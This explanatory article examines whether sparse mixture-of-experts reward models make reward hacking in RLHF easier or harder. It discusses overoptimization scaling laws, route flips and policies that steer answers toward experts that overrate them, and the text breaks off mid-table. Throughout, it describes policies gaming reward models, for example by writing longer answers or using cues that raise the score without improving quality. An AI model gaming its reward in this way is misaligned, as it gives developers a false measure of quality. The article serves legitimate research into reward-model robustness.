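# Sparse Expert Routing and the Exploitability of Reward Models

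## Reward models, sparse expert routing and what it means to exploit a score

A reward model is a neural network that scores how good an answer to a prompt is. Developers train it on preferences, usually records of which of two answers a person or another AI system liked better. They then use it to train a language model, called the policy. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), saves people from grading every answer in a training run by hand. But every reward model makes errors, and a policy that trains against one for long enough drifts towards the answers it overrates.

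Several of the largest reward models are now sparse expert models, also called mixtures of experts (MoE). Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts. A small learned layer, the router, sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to only a few of them. Researchers don't yet know whether this makes a reward model easier or harder to exploit. The question requires careful definitions, partly because "mixture-of-experts reward model" can refer to two quite different kinds of model.

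### From pairs of answers to a score

The usual training method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into ratings. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

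Training minimizes $-\log P$ over the recorded choices, which pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down until the gaps match the data. A gap of 0 implies that the judge is equally likely to prefer either answer. A gap of 0.5 implies that the judge prefers the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time, a gap of 1 implies 73%, and a gap of 2 implies 88%. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so a score of 3.1 has no meaning by itself. The percentages are only as accurate as the model's calibration.

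During policy training a second term comes in. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the objective in its standard form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (usually the policy before training), and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

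The exact solution to this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by 0.5, the gap that corresponds to a mild 62% preference. The error multiplies that answer's weight by about 2.7 when $\beta = 0.5$ and by 148 when $\beta = 0.1$. Real training runs move toward the exact solution but stop well short of it.

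### When the score rises and the quality falls

The literature calls the resulting failure reward hacking, reward gaming or overoptimization. Overoptimization has the most exact meaning of the three. It occurs when continued training raises the proxy reward, the score that the policy trains on, while the gold reward, a more trusted score used only for checking, falls. A reward model's exploitability is how much gold reward is lost at a given amount of optimization because the policy finds errors in the proxy.

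The standard way to measure this comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models far smaller than today's. The researchers replaced the human judge with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and checked its answers against the gold model along the way. They could check as often as they liked because no human had to be paid.

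They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning the proxy's scores change the policy's weights. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gold reward followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

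(This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the KL coefficient above.) The first term in each bracket is the gain from optimizing, and the second is the loss from optimizing too much. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its predictions held up to $n = 60{,}000$.

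For reinforcement learning, the same value of $\alpha$ worked for proxies of every size, so only $\beta$ changed with size. This makes $\beta$ close to a one-number measure of exploitability, and a natural way to compare a sparse reward model with a dense one, which uses all its weights on every token. The 2022 data cannot be used for this comparison because all the reward models shared the GPT-3 architecture, which has no experts or router.

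Gao and colleagues also consider the simplest kind of imperfect proxy, the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average 0.8 points of gold reward, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. The measured gold reward did fall, so the real errors must have had heavier tails or a pattern that the policy could follow. If routing adds only small random noise to the score, it should therefore waste some optimization without making the gold reward fall. To make a reward model more exploitable in the sense that further optimization lowers the gold reward, routing would have to produce errors that are large or that a policy can learn to cause.

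Two other findings from 2022 deserve less confidence. The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It changed how far the policy moved from its starting point but not the gold reward at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters also overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion, which is hard to reconcile with what NVIDIA has since observed in much larger systems.

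The protocol is still in use. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. A plain quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the fit gives little support for the logarithmic term in particular. The effect of the amount of preference data is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work varied dataset size but found no explicit law for it.

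In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all dense models from the Qwen3 family, to compare short stories, and used a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. In one run the policy's gold rating rose to 803 (on an Elo scale, as in chess), then fell to 501 by step 460. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but policies trained with judges that gave the verdict directly reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the reasoning may not explain the result, and a limited follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive. Even so, the result shows that a benchmark comparing the accuracy of sparse and dense reward models would not establish which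 are more exploitable.

### How a sparse layer handles one token

In an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer passes every token through one feed-forward network. A sparse expert layer has several such networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The arithmetic below is the same whether the model generates text or scores it.

Suppose a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, so two experts process each token. A token reaches the layer as a vector $x$. The router multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix, which gives one router score per expert. Top-k selection keeps the two highest scores. A softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, turns these scores into gate weights that sum to one. Only the two chosen experts run, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by its gate weight. The table shows the calculation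 for one coordinate of the output, using invented numbers.

| Expert | Router score | Chosen | Gate weight | Expert's output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | yes | 0.73 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| B | 1.0 | yes | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.9 | no | 0 | not computed | 0 |
| D | −1.0 | no | 0 | not computed | 0 |
| Layer output | | | | | 0.56 |

The router margin is the gap in router score between the last expert chosen and the first one left out. Here those are B and C, and the margin is 0.1. Suppose that a slightly different wording earlier in the answer raises C's router score from 0.9 to 1.05 and changes nothing else. C then replaces B, with a gate weight of 0.28. If C's output is −0.6, the layer's output falls from 0.56 to 0.12. A route flip is a change like this in the set of chosen experts, caused by a small change in the input or in the arithmetic. A dense layer has no route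 flips, so its output can change steeply but does not jump.

*The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the version above, which applies the softmax only to the selected scores. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) applies it to all the experts' scores before selecting, which would give A and B weights of 0.57 and 0.21 in the example. It also finds that $k = 1$ works. Some models add a shared expert that processes every token, so part of the layer's output stays continuous even when the routing changes. All of these designs use hard selection.

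Routing collapse occurs when the router sends most tokens to a few experts and leaves the rest undertrained. A load-balancing loss is an extra training term that penalizes uneven use of the experts. Expert capacity is the maximum number of tokens that an expert will process from one batch. In token dropping, tokens above that maximum skip the expert computation and pass to the next layer unchanged.

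### Two designs with one name

The phrase "mixture-of-experts reward model" may refer to a network with experts inside its layers and a separate routing decision for each token. *UMM-RM* (2025) deliberately builds one by copying the feed-forward weights of an ordinary language model into several experts. It trains the experts on preference data, then averages them back into a single dense layer. More often, a reward model is sparse at the token level because it started from a sparse language model.

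In the other design, the experts are whole scoring heads or whole reward models, and a gate sets how much each one counts. The clearest example is ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). Its backbone is a frozen, dense Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. *reward-lens* (2026) explains that one linear layer turns the backbone's final state into 19 scores for separate objectives, and a small gating network turns the prompt into 19 weights that sum to one. *DMoERM* (2024) and *PrefMoE* (2026) belong to the same family. *PrefMoE* scores sequences of states and actions instead of text, and its gate uses the whole trajectory to softly blend the experts' outputs.

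The difference matters for exploitation. ArmoRM's gate depends on the prompt alone, so a policy cannot shift the weights by rewording its answer. PrefMoE's gate does respond to what the policy does, but a soft blend moves gradually, and nothing drops out when one expert overtakes another. Token-level routing inside the network has neither protection. It depends on the text that the policy writes, and it switches. Evidence that gated scoring heads resist reward hacking therefore says little about token-level routing, and the reverse holds too. (Nothing prevents a developer from combining the two, with a gate over scoring heads on top of a sparse backbone.)

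### Scalar and generative reward models, and which of them are sparse

Reward models also differ in what they output. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates discriminative models from generative ones. The usual discriminative model is the scalar reward model, a language model whose text output is replaced by a small head that produces a single number. A generative reward model keeps the text output and writes its judgement, often after some reasoning.

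*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a current example, a reward model that NVIDIA made by training Qwen3-235B-A22B with reinforcement learning to compare two answers. Qwen3-235B-A22B is a sparse model with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for any token. The model first writes an assessment of both answers. It then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the pair a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its training penalizes the distance between these numbers and the reference labels, and adds a penalty of 10 for breaking the output format.

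To train the policy, NVIDIA sampled 16 answers per prompt and arranged them in a circle, comparing each answer only with the next. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The judge scores each pair in both orders, and an answer's basic reward is its average score across these comparisons. When two answers tie on helpfulness, the judge's ranking breaks the tie. If both score 4, a ranking of 3 changes the scores to 4.5 and 3.5, and a ranking of 4 reverses them. Changing one digit in the judge's text therefore reverses the winner of that comparison, though averaging reduces the effect on the reward.

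A scalar reward model computes its score directly from the network's internal state, so a route flip that causes a jump inside a layer can change the score by any amount. In a generative reward model, the jump affects the score only through the words and digits the model writes. Most small jumps will probably leave the digit unchanged, but a few will move the score by a whole point or change the written reasoning from some word onwards. It is not obvious from the architecture which kind of model gives a policy more to exploit.

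NVIDIA continued to use sparse judges in its later work. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, also used Qwen3-235B-A22B as a generative reward model, to train a sparse policy with 30 billion parameters. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA built the judge from the Ultra model itself, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. NVIDIA's stated reason is that as policies grew larger and more capable, they exploited weaknesses in the reward model more often, especially when the reward model was smaller or weaker. Generative judges with reasoning helped, but substantial failures remained, so the team enlarged both the judge and its training data.

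NVIDIA's observation conflicts with the 2022 finding that policy size hardly matters. The two are not strictly comparable, because Gao and colleagues measured two policy sizes under controlled conditions, while NVIDIA reports an impression from production work and gives no curve. But the 2022 policies were tiny by today's standards, so NVIDIA's account is probably the better guide to systems now in use.

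*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest, abandoning scalar reward models for tasks whose answers are hard to check. The policy network itself acts as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its answering and judging together. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. In each of 58 layers, a learned router picks 6 of 384 experts for every token, so reading a 1,000-token answer involves 58,000 selections. Three further layers use a fixed hash rule, and each layer also has one shared expert. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust. The proxy and gold protocol assumes that the proxy stays frozen while the policy changes. That assumption fails here because the policy and the judge share one set of routers, so every update can change both.

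These developers built judges from the strongest models at hand, which were sparse, and did not set out to test what routing does to a reward model. Its effect on exploitability remains an open question. Routing may make a reward model easier to exploit, because abrupt switches between experts, some of them poorly trained, create errors that a policy can exploit. It may make one harder to exploit, because specialized experts add capacity for the same amount of computation (three to four times as much capacity, by the estimate in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)) and so leave fewer errors to find. Or it may matter little, because the errors that policies exploit come mainly from the preference data, and every expert learned from the same data.

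## The case that sparse routing makes reward models easier to exploit

Lingling Fu and Yongfu Xue make this case most directly in *UMM-RM*, where they explain why they average the experts in their sparse reward model into one dense layer after training. Experts specialize, and some may come to rely on surface cues, such as the length of an answer or a stock template. If the router keeps sending certain inputs to such an expert, the policy can exploit the resulting errors, and training amplifies them. Preference datasets are also small, so each expert learns from fewer examples and its estimates vary more.

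Fu and Xue offer this argument as motivation and do not test each step. The first two claims are that each expert gets too little data and that a policy can direct its answers to the experts that overrate them. A third claim, which Fu and Xue do not spell out, is that with top-k selection the score jumps when the experts change.

This argument assumes that the wording of an answer decides which experts process it. In ordinary language models it largely does. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had another model write one-sentence descriptions of hundreds of experts from three sparse language models, then checked the descriptions on new text. Many of the experts' roles concerned the form of the text, such as closing LaTeX brackets, continuing phrases after "and", or favouring patent vocabulary. The researchers also tested 30 experts on prompts written for other experts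 in the same layer, and in 80% of cases the router did not select the expert being tested.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, are more sceptical of such labels. A router is a linear map, so tokens with similar internal states get similar router scores, and the resulting groups often make no sense to people. A policy can still exploit a pattern that nobody can interpret, provided the pattern repeats. In one sparse language model, the first layer sent the word "apple" to mostly the same experts in everyday and coding contexts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. The surrounding text therefore affects which experts process a word, and the policy writes much of that text. Neither study examined reward models, so neither shows that any expert raises a score because of a surface cue.

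### Fewer examples for each expert

Suppose a layer has eight experts and routes each token to two of them. If the router uses them evenly, each expert handles a quarter of the tokens. In the simplest statistical model, errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so each expert's error is twice what it would be with all the data. If the two experts' errors are independent, combining their outputs with equal weights lowers the factor for the layer from 2 to about 1.4.

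The best-known evidence that sparse models suffer on small datasets comes from ordinary language models. *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) examined why sparse models that did well in pretraining sometimes performed worse than expected after fine-tuning. It compared a sparse model with a dense one that used roughly the same amount of compute on two language-understanding tasks: CommitmentBank (250 training examples) and ReCoRD (about 138,000). The sparse model fitted the training examples faster on both tasks. On held-out examples, it did worse than the dense model on CommitmentBank but better by several percentage points on ReCoRD.

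Most preference datasets fall between those two sizes. Fu and Xue trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of two Anthropic datasets and on 7,000 from WebGPT, while Gao and colleagues used 90,000 labels in 2022. Some public collections have about 700,000 pairs. The midpoint between 250 and 138,000 on a logarithmic scale is about 5,900, so the smaller preference datasets are near the middle of the range, where the comparison has no data. The two tasks also differ in more than size, so the result does not establish where sparse models overtake dense ones.

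Training settings also affect how sparse and dense models compare. On SuperGLUE, the benchmark suite that contains both tasks, Zoph and colleagues found that sparse models did best with small batches and high learning rates, while dense models did best with nearly the opposite. The sparse model did better overall, but settings chosen for the dense model could hide almost all of its advantage. This matters for reward models because Fu and Xue trained their sparse and dense versions with identical settings. If a sparse reward model performs badly under a dense model's settings, the cause may be the settings rather than the routing.

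Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning*, saw similar overfitting. When they fine-tuned sparse language models directly on single tasks, the models sometimes did worse than dense ones that used the same amount of compute. Training first on 1,836 instruction-following tasks put the sparse models ahead, and it helped them most when labelled data was scarce. The researchers suspect that specialization makes individual experts sensitive to noise and weak on unfamiliar data, which is similar to Fu and Xue's concern. But instruction tuning is now routine, and a reward model built from an instruction-tuned checkpoint has already had it.

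The two Google studies got different results from freezing the experts. In *ST-MoE*, updating only the expert weights, about 80% of the model, badly reduced quality, while updating everything else worked about as well as updating the whole model. That suggests freezing the experts as an easy defence for a reward model with little data. But Zhou and colleagues found that freezing them lowered the average score from 37.7 to 36.2 in one of their models. They trained on a much broader mixture of tasks and suspect their models were underfitting, so the defence may still suit a small preference dataset.

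More recently, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a mechanism in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*. They pretrained small language models on a fixed number of tokens while varying how many times the text was repeated. Eight passes over the same text did little harm to dense models with 80 million parameters. Sparse models with the same number of active parameters began to degrade at four passes and performed worse than the dense ones at 32. With active parameters held constant, the harm grew with total parameters.

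The routing also settled early. A tenth of the way through training, 60% of tokens already kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next, and by the end more than 95% did. When the data is repeated, each expert therefore trains on the same small share of the text on every pass. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, let sparse models beat dense ones even at 64 passes over the data. Because dropout worked without making the routing more flexible, Jha and colleagues attribute the overfitting mainly to what the experts learn.

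Reward models may avoid the worst of this, since they usually train for only a few passes (three in *UMM-RM*), but they may still inherit fixed routing. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) adapted a sparse language model to Hebrew and found that expert assignments stayed closer to those from pretraining when there was no load-balancing loss. A reward model trained on a small preference dataset would probably keep its old assignments too. Its experts would then divide up the text by patterns that help predict words but may not help judge answers.

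The way a router divides preference data also weakens the simple calculation. Each pair has one label, but the answers contain hundreds of tokens. If a router picked 6 of 384 experts at random for every token, a given expert would receive no tokens from a 300-token answer only about 1% of the time, so almost every expert would get some training signal from almost every pair. Real routing is not random, so narrow experts will miss more answers. The last layer differs because a scalar reward model usually computes its score from the final token's state. In that layer, only the experts chosen for the final token affect the score, so each answer trains only those experts.

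Direct comparisons of sparse and dense reward models do not show the predicted deficit. In *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024) added a sparse layer to a small reward model and trained it on five datasets. Average accuracy was 69.6%, against 69.5% for the dense version. Both versions scored about 50% on one dataset and 99.8% on another, so only the other three were likely to show much difference between them. In *UMM-RM*, an unmerged sparse reward model picked the preferred answer in 55.8% of held-out helpfulness pairs, against 44.6% for the dense model. But the dense model did worse than chance, which makes it a poor baseline. Both papers' figures also measure accuracy rather than exploitability. A shortage of data per expert remains a reasonable worry when there are only a few thousand training pairs, but it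 is a weak one when there are several hundred thousand.

### Steering answers towards the expert that overrates them most

Even if every expert is accurate on average, a policy might gain by choosing among their errors. As an illustration, suppose each of eight experts adds an error to the score, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the router ignores these errors, the average error is 0. If the policy can always reach the expert with the largest error, the average becomes

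$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_8)\big] \approx 1.42.$$

On the Bradley–Terry scale, if two answers are equally good, an error of 1.42 points in favor of one produces an 81% preference for it. With 384 experts, the largest error averages just under 3 points. Real networks violate the assumptions behind these figures in several ways.

The errors are not independent, since all the experts train on the same preferences. In ArmoRM, for example, scores on most of the 19 objectives rise with verbosity. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the shared part of the error moves all the experts' scores together, so the gain from switching falls to $1.42\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

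*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough value for $\rho$. It trained reward models in which the experts are five scoring heads on a shared dense backbone. After ordinary training, the score gaps that different heads gave to the same pairs had an average correlation of 0.594. Using this as $\rho$ reduces 1.42 to 0.91. Some of the correlation comes from the heads agreeing about real preferences, so their errors are probably less correlated and 0.91 is probably too low. Adding training terms that rewarded sparse routing and distinct heads cut the correlation to 0.010, which brings the value back to almost 1.42.

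In a larger version of these reward models, with 20 heads and the same extra terms, each head was on average 15 percentage points more accurate on the prompts most strongly routed to it than the average head was on those prompts. Because the heads specialize in this way, sending a prompt to the wrong one could make the reward less accurate. A policy cannot cause that mistake here, because the router depends only on the prompt, but it might be able to with token-level routing.

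A token-level expert, however, controls much less of the score than a whole scoring head. It contributes to one layer's output for one token, and the attention layers and any shared expert run whichever experts are selected. In the sparse layers of *UMM-RM*, the shared expert has a fixed weight of 75%, so switching among the other experts can change the layer's output only a quarter as much. With that weight, the 1.42 in the illustration falls to about 0.36.

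The calculation also leaves out the choice a policy has without any experts. A policy that picks the best of eight answers scored by a dense reward model with independent unit errors gains the same 1.42. If it can choose among 1,000 answers, its average gain is 3.24. Letting it also choose among eight independent experts for each answer creates 8,000 options and raises the gain to about 3.80, an increase of roughly 0.56 rather than 1.42. *DMoERM*, which uses separate expert scorers, is also a counterexample because it showed no sign of overoptimization in best-of-$n$ selection with up to 60,000 samples.

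The steering argument is stronger for errors that recur. A chance error on one answer helps the policy once, but an error in an expert can affect many answers. Suppose a certain opening phrase sends the tokens after it to an expert that raises the score whatever the question. Once training finds the phrase, the policy can use it on every prompt. Dense reward models also have recurring errors, such as a bias towards long answers. Routing could add errors confined to a rarely used expert, which few training pairs would correct and few held-out pairs would reveal. To exploit such an error, the policy would need a cue that sends tokens to that expert without improving the answer. None of the experiments above tests for both the error and the cue.

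### Jumps in the score

Route flips create a different opportunity. When experts B and C tie for the last place, they have the same gate weight $g$, so replacing B with C changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta y = g\,\big(E_C(x) - E_B(x)\big),$$

where $E_B(x)$ and $E_C(x)$ are the two experts' outputs for the same token. Preference training does little to bring these outputs together. Only the chosen experts run, so the loss never compares B with C on that token. In a dense layer, nearby inputs pass through the same weights, and a correction to one usually carries over to the other.

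A policy can benefit from a jump in reward without access to the router. If two almost identical answers are routed to different experts, training favours the one whose route gives the higher reward, even though a reader would see no difference in quality. How often this matters depends on the size of the jumps and on how many tokens have a small router margin.

Small margins may become more common as the policy changes. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that shuffling or reversing the tokens of ordinary text lowered the top probabilities of routers in pretrained language models. If flatter router scores also mean smaller margins, a policy that has moved far from the reward model's training data would produce text on which routes flip easily. This is an extrapolation, since shuffled text is much stranger than anything a policy is likely to write.

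The weakness of the argument is that a jump can lower the score as easily as raise it. An answer of several hundred tokens involves thousands of routing decisions, and unrelated jumps partly cancel. The remainder resembles random noise, which does not necessarily lower the gold reward. A policy could exploit the jumps repeatedly only if the same cue caused a favourable jump in many different answers. The main problem would then be the expert that the cue switches to, and a smoother router would only make the change in score more gradual.

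## The case that sparse routing makes reward models harder to exploit

Larger reward models tend to leave a policy fewer errors to exploit, but a larger dense model also needs more compute for every answer it scores. *UMM-RM* notes that sparse experts can add capacity with a smaller increase in compute. If extra capacity protects a reward model, sparse routing should provide some of that protection with less compute.

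### What size does for a dense reward model

Gao and colleagues made the clearest measurement, on dense reward models. Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards, through a smaller $\beta$ in the reinforcement-learning formula. Putting the position of the peak back into the formula gives the highest gold reward that a run can reach:

$$R_{\max} = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, for example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak gold reward from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79, so the policy can train for longer and ends up better.

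The coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each doubling of size helped by about the same amount. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which is about ten doublings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that sparse models have three to four times the capacity, which is at most two doublings, or about a fifth of the improvement across the range. That would be a useful but modest gain. This calculation assumes that the trend continues at modern sizes and that sparse capacity counts for as much as dense capacity.

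Capacity did not replace data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and the larger ones needed about as many comparisons to get past that point. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust, whatever their mix of size and data. If so, extra experts help only to the extent that they lower the loss on held-out preferences. (The story judges of Raychev and colleagues, where the more accurate judges usually produced worse policies, are a reason to doubt that rule.)

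*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models closer to the sizes now in use. The researchers trained dense models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs, then used reward models from this range to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. With the 72-billion-parameter one, answer lengths stayed much more stable, and the policy had the highest style-corrected score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. Yet the two reward models had similar scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test (92.0 and 95.2).

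Training against the 7-billion-parameter model also tended to collapse. Stabilizing measures extended the usable run from 350 steps to 950. The best checkpoint, at step 950, scored 50.8 on ArenaHard, against 48.7 for an earlier variant at step 550. Its style-corrected score was lower, however, at 45.8 against 46.6. The difference is small and the two runs used different reward processing, but the pattern fits a policy learning style rather than substance.

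These experiments have no gold reward curve, so they give no value of $\beta$ to compare with the 2022 figures. Size was also not the only influence on quality. A 14-billion-parameter reward model built from Qwen3 scored 91.7 on RewardBench at best, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter model built from the older Qwen2.5. A poor starting checkpoint can therefore cancel the benefit of doubling the size, and a comparison of sparse and dense reward models from different families could easily measure the effect of the checkpoint instead of the routing.

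Scaling up can also make a reward model easier to exploit if the policy grows with it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses the evidence for larger proxies alongside an older finding that more capable agents often reach higher proxy reward and lower true reward. A developer who builds the policy and the reward model from the same sparse checkpoint gives the extra capacity to both.

### Total or active parameters

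Comparing dense models cannot show whether active or total parameter count matters, because dense models use all their parameters on every token. NVIDIA's judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, would fall between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter dense models in the comparison above if ranked by its 22 billion active parameters, but far above the 72-billion one if ranked by its 235 billion total parameters.

Experiments on ordinary language models suggest that the benefit of sparsity depends on the task. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) varied total parameters, active parameters and the number of experts per token under fixed compute budgets. Memorization improved with total parameters. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned more accurately. A reward model needs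 memory to notice a false date and reasoning to notice a gap in a proof, so a sparse one may be better protected against invented facts than against bad arguments, though nobody has tested this.

Sparsity itself may also help. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that activating only a few experts filters out noise in the input features, which lets a sparse model generalize better than a dense one of the same total size. The supporting experiments trained probes, which are small predictors, on the frozen internal states of language models, and probes with experts withstood noise better than a single linear probe. However, a single linear probe is a weak baseline, and a large dense reward model can also learn to ignore irrelevant features.

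### A theorem about sensitivity

A mathematical argument for total parameters concerns the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply a function can respond to a change in its input. It is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If $L = 2$, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. For a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the constant is the length of the weight vector, $\|w\|$.

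Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that a function with $P$ parameters that memorizes $N$ examples in $D$ dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{ND/P}$. The bound depends on the total number of parameters, regardless of how much computation the function uses. More parameters therefore permit a smoother function but don't guarantee one. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) asked whether sparse models can achieve this added smoothness.

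Their theorem covers a simple case. Someone divides the training data into $E$ groups in advance and sends each group to its own linear expert. Each expert fits its group by least squares, with weights $w_i^*$, while a dense linear model fits all the data with weights $w^*$. Then

$$\|w^*\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{E}\Big(\|w_i^*\| - \epsilon_1\|X^\top y\| - \epsilon_2\sum_{j\neq i}\|X_j^\top y_j\|\Big)_+^{2}.$$

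Here $X$ and $y$ hold all inputs and targets, $X_j$ and $y_j$ hold those of group $j$, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The number $\epsilon_1$ is small when each group lies close to its own subspace, and $\epsilon_2$ is small when the groups' subspaces are at right angles. If both are zero and all experts have weight vectors of the same length, the bound becomes $\|w^*\| \ge \sqrt{E}\,\|w_i^*\|$. Each expert is then less sensitive than the dense model by a factor of at least $\sqrt{E}$, which is about 5.7 for 32 experts.

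Suppose there are two experts. The first handles inputs that vary only along one axis, with a target of 3 times the input, and the second handles inputs that vary only along a perpendicular axis, with a target of 4 times the input. The experts have weights $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$, so their Lipschitz constants are 3 and 4. The dense model has to fit both groups, so its weights are $(3,4)$ and its constant is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. If both targets were 3 times the input, the dense constant would be about 4.2, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times each expert's constant of 3.

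The dense model's extra sensitivity comes entirely from the axis that a group doesn't use. Moving a first-group input along the second axis changes the dense model's output by 4 per unit but doesn't change the first expert's output.

To apply this to reward models, suppose preference data teach one that a block of code improves answers to programming questions. A dense linear scorer would give a poem the same bonus for containing code, while a separate expert for poems would never have learned that bonus. But the theorem assumes the routing is fixed in advance, and a policy writes the text that determines the routing. Adding code to a poem may send those tokens to the programming expert, which would remove the protection. For learned routing, Puigcerver and colleagues prove a separate bound with an extra term, which grows when experts disagree near a routing boundary.

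Separate experts can also be more sensitive than a dense model. Suppose one expert handles the input 1 and another handles the input −1, both with a target of 2. A dense linear model with weight $w$ has squared error $(w-2)^2 + (-w-2)^2 = 2w^2 + 8$, so its best weight is 0. The best weights for the experts are 2 and −2. The dense model therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 0, compared with 2 for each expert, but it predicts 0 for both inputs, while the experts predict both targets exactly. Low sensitivity is useful only in a model that is also accurate, since a reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a Lipschitz constant of 0.

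### Image classifiers under attack

Puigcerver and colleagues then tested trained image classifiers. The dense model was a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The sparse version, V-MoE, replaced every second feed-forward layer with 32 experts and used two of them for each patch. Both models were trained on JFT-300M, a private Google image collection, and then on ImageNet.

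The attacker made small changes to the pixels over 40 steps to maximize the classifier's loss. On JFT-300M, attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 0.001 raised the dense model's error from 60.7% to 74.4%. V-MoE had a lower error than the dense model across a wide range of limits on pixel change, on both datasets, even though the attacks altered many of its expert choices.

V-MoE was also more accurate before any attack, and the two models' errors rose in similar ways as the attacks grew stronger.

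| Model | Operations per image (billions) | JFT-300M error, no attack | ImageNet error, no attack | ImageNet error, no attack, after training on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (dense) | 8.9 | 60.7% | 19.3% | 51.7% |
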